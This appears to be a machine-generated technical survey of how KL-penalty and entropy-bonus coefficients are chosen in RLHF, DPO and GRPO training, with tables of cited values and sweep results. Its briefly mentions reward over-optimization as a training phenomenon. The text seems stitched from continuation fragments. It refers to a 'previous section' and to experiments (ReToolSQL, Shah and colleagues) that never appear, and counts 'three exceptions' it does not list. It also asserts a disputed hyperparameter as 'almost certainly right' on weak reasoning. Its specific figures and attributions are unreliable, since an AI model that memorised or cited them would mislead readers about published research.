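Different reward units don't explain the gap between 0.05 and 0.001, because Stiennon et al., Wu et al. and Bai et al. all used reward models whose score differences are log-odds. If one response scores 1 point more than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. The KL penalty reaches 1 point when the policy is 20 nats from the reference policy at β = 0.05, 50 nats at 0.02, and 1,000 nats at 0.001.

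Bai and colleagues report that the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so their penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. A lead of 0.1 points corresponds to a predicted preference of 52.5%, barely better than chance. The spread of scores can differ between reward models, but the Anthropic team clearly penalized drift much less than the OpenAI teams did. Bai and colleagues say there is "no good reason" to measure reward in these raw score points, and that they did so for simplicity and because earlier work had.

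Anthropic wrote that the KL penalty "likely" had a very minor impact, a judgment based on the penalty's small size. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) presents this as a finding, saying that Anthropic "did not find significant effects" of the penalty on training. Its readers would reasonably assume that Anthropic had compared training with and without the penalty.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used a KL coefficient of 0.01 for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. The paper gives no comparison to support either number or the decision to halve the coefficient for larger models. The team converted the reward model's output to log-odds and then whitened it, shifting and rescaling the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, partly to balance the reward with the KL penalty. With this scaling, a coefficient of 0.01 means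 that 100 nats of KL cancel out one standard deviation of reward. Using 0.01 without the whitening could therefore give a different balance between reward and KL.

*Baichuan 2* (2023), from the Chinese developer Baichuan, describes decaying the KL coefficient from 0.2 to 0.005 in training runs of 350 iterations. Someone who copied only the 0.2 would keep the penalty at a level that Baichuan used only at the start. The description doesn't explain how the team chose the two values.

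### The 0.1 of direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model and without sampling from the policy during training. It uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If a policy is optimal for some reward, the formula implies that the reward is

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

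Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The predicted probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is then

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Training adjusts the policy to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

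β has the same role here as in RLHF, although no penalty appears as a separate term. Suppose people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. With β = 0.1, the two log-ratios have to differ by 10, so the policy has to multiply the reference's odds between the two responses by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With β = 1, it has to multiply them by only 2.7.

The customary β for DPO is 0.1, but the original experiments provide little support for preferring it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports a test in which GPT-2-large learned to continue movie reviews with positive sentiment. The team trained DPO with β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO with target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. Including the other methods, the test took 22 runs, and the team measured reward and divergence every 100 steps in each. This was a proper sweep, but it was designed to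 compare DPO with other methods across a range of divergences, not to find the best β.

The team says it did not meaningfully tune β for summarization, where it had no exact measure of quality and relied on GPT-4 to judge the results. DPO still beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The team presents the lack of tuning as a strength of the method, and this is useful for anyone who can't run a sweep, but the result doesn't show that a β of 0.1 is better than 0.05 or 0.5.

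By 2025, β = 0.1 had become a convention. *Bielik v3 Small* (2025), a report on a family of small language models, describes that value as "in accordance with best practices" for a DPO variant called DPO-Positive. In the next stage of the project, the team trained with GRPO and a coefficient of 0.001. The second value is a hundred times smaller because the team followed a different convention for each algorithm.

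### GRPO and the move to 0.001

The GRPO algorithm comes from DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper by DeepSeek on training a model to solve mathematics problems. Accounts of the paper's KL coefficient conflict. Hugging Face, which maintains the TRL library, publishes settings for reproducing well-known papers in its *Paper Index*. There, Hugging Face writes that DeepSeekMath "doesn't specify its hyperparameters" and substitutes those of a later DeepSeek model. Other accounts attribute a coefficient of 0.04 to the paper.

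The KL coefficient of 0.04 usually credited to DeepSeekMath is almost certainly right, because a reader is more likely to miss a line of settings in a long paper than to invent a specific number. The value in the TRL entry is forty times smaller, so someone who used it to reproduce DeepSeekMath would train with a much weaker penalty.

The substitute value comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO. Hugging Face quotes the report as setting "the KL coefficient to 0.001". DeepSeek's team put the KL term in the loss and periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy. They explain that thousands of training steps can take the policy far from its starting point, and that they wanted to balance exploration with stability.

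Resetting the reference model weakens the effective KL coefficient (see the previous section), so a team that copies 0.001 but keeps the reference fixed applies a stronger long-run penalty than DeepSeek did.

Hugging Face also quotes an unusually high clip ratio of 10 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with the usual 0.2, which gives a band of 0.8 to 1.2. DeepSeek's small coefficient therefore came with very loose limits on individual updates. Hugging Face's separate entry for DeepSeek-R1, which follows a public recipe for a 7-billion-parameter model, keeps the coefficient of 0.001 but omits the clip ratio.

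Anthropic's 2022 assistant and DeepSeek-R1 were both trained with a KL coefficient of 0.001, but this is probably a coincidence. Anthropic subtracted the penalty from a raw reward-model score, while DeepSeek added it to the loss after GRPO had rescaled the rewards.

### The values and their evidence

The table lists the positive KL coefficients and the evidence given for each. Rows marked "history" describe methods from before 2025. They can help trace where a coefficient came from, but they are not a guide to current practice.

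| Work | Year | Reward | β | Placement | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 (history) | reward model, summaries | 0.05 | reward | partial comparison, with an earlier reward model |
| Wu and colleagues | 2021 (history) | reward model, book summaries | mostly 0.02 | reward | none stated; tried 0.01 and 0.03 |
| InstructGPT | 2022 (history) | reward model, instructions | 0.02 | reward | sweep |
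| Bai and colleagues | 2022 (history) | reward model, dialogue | 0.001 | reward | scans mentioned, no comparison given with the value |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 (history) | whitened reward-model score | 0.01 or 0.005, by model size | reward | none stated |
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | 2023 (history) | preference pairs, no reward model | 0.1 customary | loss | sweep on one task, to compare methods |
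| DeepSeekMath | 2024 (history) | mathematics problems | 0.04, as usually cited | loss | accounts conflict on the value itself |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | mainly rule-based checks | 0.001 | loss | none stated |

A team marked "None stated" may still have run comparisons. Wu and colleagues evidently looked at three values, and a laboratory that trains models for months will usually see several settings fail. But other researchers can't use unpublished evidence, and they can't tell whether a coefficient was based on such evidence or guessed.

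### How a number spreads

Later work on the same summarization task kept the KL coefficient of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues had used. *REBEL* (2024), which introduces another training algorithm, uses this value on the same Reddit summaries for PPO, two simpler reinforcement learning methods and REBEL itself, and also sets β = 0.05 for DPO. Using one value for every method keeps the nominal objective the same, but it can still favor one of them.

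A published setting can become a default through an intermediary. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a KL coefficient (β) of 0.05 as the default suggested by Huang and colleagues. The team tuned β for their baseline, ordinary PPO, and improved its score on the gold reward, their stand-in for human judgment, so the default was not the best value for PPO in their setup. They kept the default for their new method because they lacked the computing power to tune both. Their method still beat PPO, so the inherited value probably didn't cause the result, but tuning it might have changed the size of the gain.

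Software libraries spread settings even more easily, because a default applies unless the user changes it. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) started from a modified copy of TRL and inherited its default PPO settings. It then trained both PPO and its own method at several KL coefficients and compared the trade-off between reward and divergence. This is a reasonable way to use a default, since the first runs take little work to set up and the later ones show whether the conclusion depends on the inherited value.

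Defaults also change between versions. TRL once included a controller that adjusted β during training, but according to Lambert a later rewrite removed it. The KL coefficient of 0.05 in open-instruct matches the one in the 2020 summarization work, but open-instruct applies the penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

For GRPO, many projects use 0.001. Hugging Face lists it for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained in 2025. The Bielik team used it with a "low-variance" KL loss, which is usually another name for the k3 estimate. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) uses the same two settings, as does the GRPO baseline in *Agentic ESOpt* (2026). This suggests that the three teams worked from similar configuration files. None of their descriptions compares 0.001 with another value.

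The other settings vary much more than the coefficient. Among the configurations that use 0.001, the learning rate ranges from 3 × 10⁻⁷ for INTELLECT-2 to 4 × 10⁻⁵ in Hugging Face's recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a factor of more than 100. The *Agentic ESOpt* baseline trained for only 20 rounds at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In a run that short, the policy may have moved too little for a coefficient of 0.001 to have much effect.

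Copying a value is less risky when the team measures its side effects. *Euston* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether mathematical statements are true, using the verl library and a coefficient of 0.001. The team notes that this low value leaves the model free to move far from the reference, so they treat their test of the model's general abilities as essential to the experiment. The test can show whether 0.001 did unacceptable damage, though not whether it was the best choice.

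*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) had already reported that the best coefficient changed with the reward model, which is a reason not to treat any of these numbers as a constant. Overall performance fell sharply as β shrank with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but held up much better at smaller values with a 70-billion-parameter one.

### Recipes that set β to zero

Many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents drop the KL penalty. The table shows where each zero coefficient comes from, based on accounts by Hugging Face and Lambert. Dr. GRPO and GSPO are modified versions of GRPO, and DAPO is an open-source training system that builds on it.

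| Recipe | Year | Where the zero comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 2025 | the paper's description of the method |
| Dr. GRPO | 2025 | the training settings in its code repository |
| GSPO | 2025 | a comment on GitHub |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | the paper, which gives faster improvement as the reason |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | the developer's report |
| TMax | 2026 | a comparison with a small penalty |

A KL coefficient of zero can be copied from earlier work like any other value. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes dropping the KL term to follow DAPO. In a separate control experiment, the team tried penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 and found that 0.001 worked better. They tested no smaller penalty in that experiment, so it can't show whether one would have worked better still. The F-GRPO and Euston teams both trained with verl in 2026 but made different choices about the penalty.

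The loss formula in a paper doesn't show whether the KL penalty was active. *DeepTool* (2026), which covers training models to use tools while reasoning, prints the full GRPO loss, including β and the estimate of the KL divergence, but its list of settings gives β as 0.0, so the penalty had no effect.

Accounts conflict on whether training for Kimi, a series of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes a KL-type penalty. According to Lambert, the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference model. He says training instead compares the probability of the sampled text under the policy being updated with its probability under the policy that generated it, and ignores the gradient where the logarithm of their ratio falls outside a set interval. Someone could loosely call this a KL-type control, since it limits how far the two distributions differ. But it doesn't pull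 the model back toward its starting checkpoint, so the KL coefficient β is effectively zero in Lambert's description.

GLM-5, from another Chinese developer, uses a similar mask. Lambert attributes the change to the growth of tool use. When tasks have many steps and separate programs generate text and update the model, the policy that produced the data can differ from the one being trained. In the TMax project, training became less stable when the model took more than 10 turns, but not when it took fewer than 5. A penalty against the original checkpoint doesn't directly address this mismatch. The teams that moved to β = 0 still restrain the policy by other means, so a team that copies only the zero may get a less stable run.

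### What the public record leaves out

The OpenAI and Anthropic values in the first table date from 2022 or earlier. They don't show what either company uses now, how it scales its rewards, or whether it still has a KL penalty. Most of the newer entries come from developers that release their models' weights, so the published record describes those developers' practice better than that of companies with closed models.

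## What published sweeps of the KL coefficient found

Results from published sweeps of the KL coefficient β conflict on whether the penalty helps. When the reward model was trained on human preferences, quality peaked at an intermediate value in OpenAI's early sweeps, but the best result in a 2026 sweep came from the smallest value tried. When a program checked the answers, β = 0 usually did about as well as a small penalty, or better. Differences in reward quality and run length explain much of the conflict, and some of the reported differences in results are small enough to be chance.

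### Ratings by people

In the 2020 summarization project, labelers' opinion of the summaries rose and then fell as Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty. OpenAI ran a similar test for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team trained versions of GPT-3 with PPO against a 6-billion-parameter reward model that predicted the preferences of about 40 contractors. Each run used 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts. The team also mixed in updates on GPT-3's original training text, because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

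Ouyang and colleagues then varied β and asked labelers to rate the resulting models' answers. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor ratings, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The poor rating at 2 is unsurprising, since half a nat of divergence then cancels a whole point of reward. The poor rating at 0 is more informative because it shows that people disliked the model trained without the penalty. They don't report how many seeds they used for this comparison, although they used three for a test of longer training.

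A second sweep in the same appendix tested whether a strong enough penalty could protect the model's other abilities. The team removed the mixed-in training text, used the original GPT-3 model as the reference, and raised β as far as 2.0 on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Scores on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuAD, stayed below GPT-3's even at the highest setting, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing in enough of the original training text restored the scores. One likely reason the penalty fell short is that it acts only on responses to the training prompts, so it restrains behavior on other kinds of prompt only indirectly.

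### Over-optimization

Human ratings are expensive, so it is hard to collect enough of them to trace how quality changes during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies on the proxy reward and recorded both the proxy and gold rewards.

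The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. This is over-optimization: past some point, the policy gains proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward in reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where a and b depend on the proxy, and the starting policy has a gold reward of zero. (They call these constants α and β, but they have nothing to do with the entropy and KL coefficients.) Setting the derivative a − b log d − b to zero puts the peak at

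$$d^* = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*.$$

With x = d/d*, R(d) divided by its peak value is x(1 − log x), which does not depend on a or b. The formula therefore predicts that, for any proxy, the fraction of the peak lost by ending training at the wrong divergence depends only on x.

| Final KL, relative to the best KL | Share of the largest possible gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| one fifth | 81% |
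| half | 95% |
| equal | 100% |
| double | 92% |
| five times | 44% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

Training to half or twice the best KL makes the policy only slightly worse. Beyond that range, overshooting the best KL does much more harm than undershooting it by the same factor, and at e² ≈ 7.4 times the best KL the policy is no better than it was before training.

In the three summarization runs by Stiennon and colleagues, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the final KL by five. If KL responded as strongly to β here, doubling the ideal coefficient would keep about 80% of the possible gain, while halving it would keep less than half. These percentages are rough because they combine results from two different tasks, but they suggest that with a learned reward and a long run, a penalty that is too strong is safer than one that is too weak.

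### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues set β to zero in most of their experiments, but in one they tried several penalties with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on the policy's KL from its starting point, with or without a penalty. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, as stopping the run early would.

By contrast, proxy reward at the same KL was higher in policies trained with a penalty. This is consistent with the objective, since the best policy for a given β has the highest proxy reward available at its divergence. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between them. Someone watching only the training reward would have thought the penalized runs were better.

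The authors warn that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and say they had seen some evidence of this. They mostly used default PPO settings. They could not explain why PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty.

Early stopping needs a signal for when to stop. Gao and colleagues could check a gold reward at any step, but most teams have only occasional human ratings. A penalty that makes the policy settle near a good divergence is useful to those teams even if it doesn't improve the curve. InstructGPT used the same kind of prompts, models and rewards as Gao and colleagues, and its poor ratings at β = 0 may be a result of stopping too late. A run of fixed length with no penalty could easily have passed its peak.

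The same experiments show why the best β changes with the reward model. For reinforcement learning, one value of a fitted every size of proxy, and only b varied. Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards, so b must have been smaller for them. The KL at which gold reward peaks is very sensitive to b. If a/b is 3, for example, the peak is at e⁴, or about 55 nats, and reducing b by a tenth moves it to 106. The size of the policy mattered much less: policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL. A team that collects more preference data or trains a larger reward model should therefore expect its old β to be too strong. The results in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* fit this pattern.

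### A sweep where the weakest penalty won

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) swept β for online DPO. In this method, the policy generates two responses to each prompt, a judge model picks the better one, and a DPO update makes the policy favor it. The updated policy then generates the next pairs. The task was creative writing, and the policy and judge were both Qwen3 models, with 4 billion parameters each in the standard setup.

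The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes. Its verdicts were converted into Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. The values of β were 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002.

Among the points in training with a saved KL measurement, the highest gold rating was 357 at β = 0.1 and 1,122 at β = 0.002. The full record for β = 0.1 reaches about 378. Even compared with 378, a rating of 1,122 implies odds of more than 70 to 1 on the usual Elo scale that the gold judge would pick the β = 0.002 policy's stories. Lowering β did not always raise the rating, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01, but the usual DPO coefficient of 0.1 was the worst of the five. The smaller coefficients raised both the gold rating and the training judge's rating, so the runs were probably still on the rising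 part of the curve above.

Raychev and colleagues caution that the best value was the lowest they tested, so the optimum could be lower still. They don't name a safe divergence because they smoothed the KL measurements before saving them. The gold judge agreed with 79% of the Reddit votes on human-written stories, but nobody has measured how well it judges stories written by a trained policy. It also belongs to the same model family as the policies and the other judges.

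The runs in the sweep were also short, with ratings ending at step 260. Longer runs in the same paper used the standard β of 0.02. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the policy's gold rating reached 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. An 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 with this kind of judge. The sweep used a judge that answered directly, and ratings fell less from their peaks with such judges. With a reasoning judge and a few hundred more steps, a larger β might have done better than a smaller one.

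A policy could also lose variety while earning a high gold rating. In the standard setup with a direct-answer judge, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its highest-rated point in training began with the same line.

### Sweeps with verifiable rewards

The effects are much smaller when a program checks the answers. In *iGRPO*, Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2026) describe a version of GRPO in which the model first writes several drafts, then sees its best draft along with the problem and tries to improve on it. In their standard 7-billion-parameter experiment, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for one pass through the 7,500 problems in MATH. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and the score at β = 0 is that model's average over six mathematics benchmarks.

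| KL coefficient | Average score | Change from no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.87 | – |
| 0.0001 | 70.23 | +0.36 |
| 0.001 | 69.31 | −0.56 |
| 0.01 | 69.91 | +0.04 |

The highest and lowest scores belong to neighboring values, and a penalty of 0.01 did about as well as none. This looks like noise. If β had no effect, the four runs would be four repeats of one experiment, and their standard deviation of 0.38 points would be an estimate of the variation between runs. The difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of 0.54 points, so the 0.36-point lead of 0.0001 over 0 means very little. The team averaged each score over many sampled answers, which reduces the noise from testing but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

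Hatamizadeh and colleagues sensibly chose β = 0 because it makes training simpler and uses less compute, and because no other value was clearly better. Other choices mattered more. For example, going from four responses per problem to eight raised the score by 2.1 points.

In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a more regular pattern. Their method changes GRPO's advantages so that most of the training signal comes from making wrong answers less likely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 7,500 problems, but for 20 passes, with β at 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. They measured accuracy with one attempt per problem and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The table shows results on three of their five benchmarks, along with those for ordinary GRPO at β = 0.005.

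| Benchmark | GRPO, β = 0.005 | AGPO, β = 0.001 | AGPO, β = 0.0005 | AGPO, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1 attempt | 76.2 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| Olympiad, 1 attempt | 37.5 | 37.4 | 38.0 | 38.6 |
| AIME 2024, 1 attempt | 28.4 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| MATH, 256 attempts | 94.7 | 96.3 | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| Olympiad, 256 attempts | 72.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| AIME 2024, 256 attempts | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |

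With one attempt, a weaker KL penalty gave higher accuracy on all five benchmarks. Averaged over the five, accuracy was 42.5% at β = 0.001, 43.0% at 0.0005 and 43.7% at 0. All five benchmarks tested the same three trained models, so if the run at β = 0 happened to go well, it would have scored higher on every benchmark. The effect is probably real, because it is larger than the differences in the iGRPO sweep and accuracy rose each time β was lowered, but repeat runs are needed to confirm it.

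Xu and colleagues also report that performance at β = 0 declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of gradient steps. Their batch sizes imply nearly 600 steps in a run of 20 passes, so the decline could begin within a run of the usual length. They still recommend β = 0, but with no penalty the result depends on when training stops, as it did for Gao and colleagues.

### A gain that may come from the coefficient

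The first two columns of the table show that at β = 0.001, AGPO's accuracy with one attempt is within 0.1 points of GRPO's on all three benchmarks. AGPO leads by 1.0 to 1.7 points only when its penalty is zero. The comparison doesn't include GRPO with a penalty of zero, so the lead could come from removing the penalty rather than from other differences between the methods.

Removing the penalty might have helped GRPO just as much, or it might have hurt it. Xu and colleagues argue that their method needs the penalty less, because lowering the probability of wrong answers leaves the remaining probability spread over many alternatives. We can't tell from the published numbers how much of the difference comes from the new advantage formula and how much from the change in β. AGPO's lead with 256 attempts is better supported, since it remains at every β they tried.

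This is a common risk when researchers tune a coefficient for their own method but use the usual value for the baseline. Here the two effects are about the same size, which readers can see only because the team published its sweep.

### Cases where removing the penalty did harm

The comparisons in F-GRPO, TMax and the main experiments by Shah and colleagues also favored a low coefficient or none.

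In the three exceptions, the policy became too narrow or the updates became unreliable, which can happen even with a perfect reward. Without a KL penalty, the ReToolSQL policy lost its entropy early, the asynchronous runs by Shah and colleagues were unstable, and Xu and colleagues saw performance decline in long training. The checker was not obviously at fault in any of these cases.

### Why the results disagree

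| Sweep | Task | Values of β | Measure of quality | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | following instructions | 0 to 2 | ratings by labelers | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Gao and colleagues | following instructions | several, including 0 | gold reward model | no difference at equal KL |
| Raychev and colleagues | creative writing | 0.002 to 0.1 | gold judge model | 0.002, the lowest tried |
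| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | mathematics | 0 to 0.01 | correct answers | no clear difference |
| Xu and colleagues | mathematics | 0 to 0.001 | correct answers | 0 |

The reward is the most important difference between these sweeps. With a poor reward model, the policy's quality peaks a short distance from the reference policy and then falls, so training needs a strong penalty or an early stop. With a better reward model, quality peaks further out. With an accurate checker, quality on the skill it tests may never start to fall, and a penalty can only slow learning or keep it stable. If a reward model's errors are occasionally enormous, even a small divergence can let the policy exploit them.

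How much the policy needs to change depends on the starting checkpoint, and the KL penalty has less effect when little change is needed. The model in the iGRPO sweep had already learned to reason from a stronger model. Its six benchmark scores before training average 67.8 (the paper prints 61.93, which doesn't match the individual scores), so training at β = 0 added only about 2 points. Changing β made more difference for Xu and colleagues' model, which improved from 63.1% to 77.2% on MATH and from 13.9% to 30.1% on AIME 2024.

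Short runs also bias a sweep towards finding that β is unimportant or that lower is better. The penalty grows only as the policy moves away from the reference model, so one pass through the data may be too short to distinguish a β of 0.0001 from 0. Over twenty passes, the penalty has time to matter and an unpenalized policy has time to deteriorate. A team planning a long run therefore can't rely on a short sweep.

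The sweeps also tested ranges that hardly overlap. InstructGPT's best values lie above the whole range that Xu and colleagues tested, and the lowest positive value in the creative-writing sweep is twice the highest value Xu and colleagues tested. The reward scales differ too, so equal coefficients would not mean equal penalties relative to the reward. One sweep's finding that lower coefficients are better and another's that zero is bad can both be true, because they describe different parts of the range.

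None of the five reports the number of training seeds with its comparison of coefficients. This omission matters a great deal for differences of half a percentage point but little for a difference of more than 700 Elo points, though even there one failed run could exaggerate the trend.

### Whether a reliable checker makes the penalty unnecessary

The argument for setting β = 0 in RLVR is that a correct checker makes the KL penalty unnecessary. The penalty keeps the policy close to text on which a reward model is accurate, but a correct checker is accurate on any text. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

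For a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, we can calculate what the penalty costs. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p₀, the best policy for a given β solves it with probability

$$p = \frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p_0+p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

On a hard problem with p₀ = 0.01, the best policy succeeds 60% of the time at β = 0.2 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, the chance of a wrong answer is negligible. Moving from 1% to near certainty requires a divergence of only log(1/p₀) = 4.6 nats, which subtracts 0.0046 from the reward at β = 0.001. GRPO's usual penalty has a slightly different best policy, but at this β that policy still answers wrongly only about 0.1% of the time.

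In principle, then, a small penalty barely reduces accuracy. If accuracy drops in practice, as it did for Xu and colleagues, the cause must be the path that training takes. The penalty may slow learning, or it may limit changes in wording and style that occur during training but don't affect correctness.

The formula also shows that the penalty helps keep the policy's solutions varied, even when a perfect checker makes the penalty unnecessary for preventing reward hacking. With β = 0, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, including one that has memorized a single solution. With any positive β, the best policy keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model and removes only the wrong ones.

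It is doubtful that the small coefficients in common use deliver this benefit. If they did, a penalty should help the model solve more problems in 256 attempts. GRPO at β = 0.005 solved 94.7% of the MATH problems this way, fewer than the 96.7% that the model solved before training. AGPO solved 96.6% with no penalty, and adding one did not help. In these experiments, the advantage formula preserved variety better than the KL term did. Similarly, InstructGPT's sweep found that mixing in the original training text protected the model's other abilities, while the penalty did not.

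Checkers also make mistakes. A program that compares final answers will reward a lucky guess or a flawed argument that reaches the right answer, and one that runs tests will reward code that passes them by a trick. Some RLVR setups use a model instead of a program. Hatamizadeh and colleagues replaced their checker with GPT-5, which scored each solution between 0 and 1, and the average on the six benchmarks rose from 69.87 to 70.81. The judge caused no visible harm in one pass through the data, but the original reason for the KL penalty applies again when a model assigns the reward.

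For a short run on mathematics problems with a reliable checker and fresh responses, the evidence supports β = 0 as a starting point. The case for it is weaker for long runs, asynchronous training and tasks where the policy could exploit flaws in the checker. In those settings, a team that sets β to zero needs another way to notice if the policy gets worse, such as regularly testing it on held-out problems and tracking its entropy.

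## Choosing the weight of an entropy bonus

Setting β to zero also removes the entropy bonus contained in the KL penalty. A team can add a separate bonus with its own coefficient α, but fixed values of α have worked poorly for language models. If α is too low, the bonus doesn't prevent entropy collapse, in which the policy becomes nearly deterministic early in training and stops exploring. If α is too high, entropy explodes, and the policy spreads its probability over so many tokens that its text becomes incoherent. The range of α that avoids both problems can be narrow, and it shifts when the data or other settings change.

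### Origins in games and robot control

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) traces the entropy bonus to Williams and Peng (1991). Reinforcement learning strengthens the best of the actions an agent has tried, so an agent that never tries the best available action can settle on a mediocre one. The bonus rewards randomness, which keeps the agent trying alternatives. A3C (2016), an algorithm that runs many copies of an agent in parallel, and PPO made the bonus common.

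The customary weight is 0.01. Schulman and colleagues used it when they tested PPO on Atari games, but they published no comparison with other weights. They used no bonus for simulated robots. There is better evidence for using a bonus than for setting its weight to 0.01. Shen cites experiments on games and robots in which a bonus helped substantially, and theoretical work on why it makes optimization easier.

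Those agents usually choose among at most a few hundred actions, while a language model chooses among tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point.

### What a large vocabulary does to the bonus

With β = 0, the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to exp(r/α). For a single token in a longer response, r is the chance of reaching a correct answer after choosing that token. Suppose there are G good tokens and W bad ones, and choosing a bad one lowers this chance by δ. The best policy then chooses a bad token with probability

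$$\frac{W}{W + G\,e^{\delta/\alpha}}.$$

The table uses δ = 0.05, because a model can often recover from one odd word. It compares a game that has one good action and nine bad ones with a language model that has five good tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000.

| α | Chance of a bad action in the game | Chance of a bad token in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.003 | 0.00% | 0.12% |
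| 0.005 | 0.04% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 5.7% | 99% |

At the customary α = 0.01, the game-playing agent makes an occasional mistake, while the language model writes almost nothing but noise. Raising α from 0.003 to 0.01 increases the language model's share of bad tokens from one in a thousand to nearly all of them. Even at α = 0.003, about two-thirds of 1,000-token responses would contain at least one bad token if every position were like this one.

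The tolerable α is proportional to δ. If a bad token lowers the reward by half as much, the same damage occurs at half the α. The size of this loss varies between positions, prompts and models, so an α that is harmless in some places can do severe damage in others. The strength of α, like that of β, also depends on how the program scales the reward.

Entropy is a poor measure of useful variety. If a policy gives its most likely token a probability of 0.99 and the remaining 0.01 goes to one sensible alternative, the entropy is 0.056 nats. If the 0.01 is instead spread evenly over the other 99,999 tokens in the vocabulary, the entropy is 0.171 nats, so the bonus is about three times as large even though the variety is useless.

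At most positions in a response, only a few tokens make sense. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics and found that one token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. An ordinary entropy bonus applies at all of these positions, including those where only one token makes sense.

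Shen derives an upper bound on how much reward a policy can lose when training includes an entropy bonus. When the only correct response is T tokens long, the bound includes the term αT log V, where α is the weight of the bonus and V is the vocabulary size. With T = 1,000, V = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this term is 11.5, while a correct response earns a reward of 1. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee anything, but it doesn't show that training will fail.

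In a more direct test on an artificial problem with 100,000 actions, the entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when 5 or fewer were. Shen proposes computing the entropy over only the most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. This version still helped when few actions were optimal. Because α then multiplies a different quantity, a value tuned for this version doesn't carry over to the ordinary bonus.

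### Experiments with a fixed α

The most informative sweep is in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Skywork AI. The researchers took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already completed one stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics and trained it further with a version of GRPO, without a KL penalty, at five values of α. At 0.0001, entropy kept falling toward zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, it eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, sooner at the larger values. None of the five values kept entropy stable, although they span a factor of 100. A workable α may exist between 0.0001 and 0.0005.

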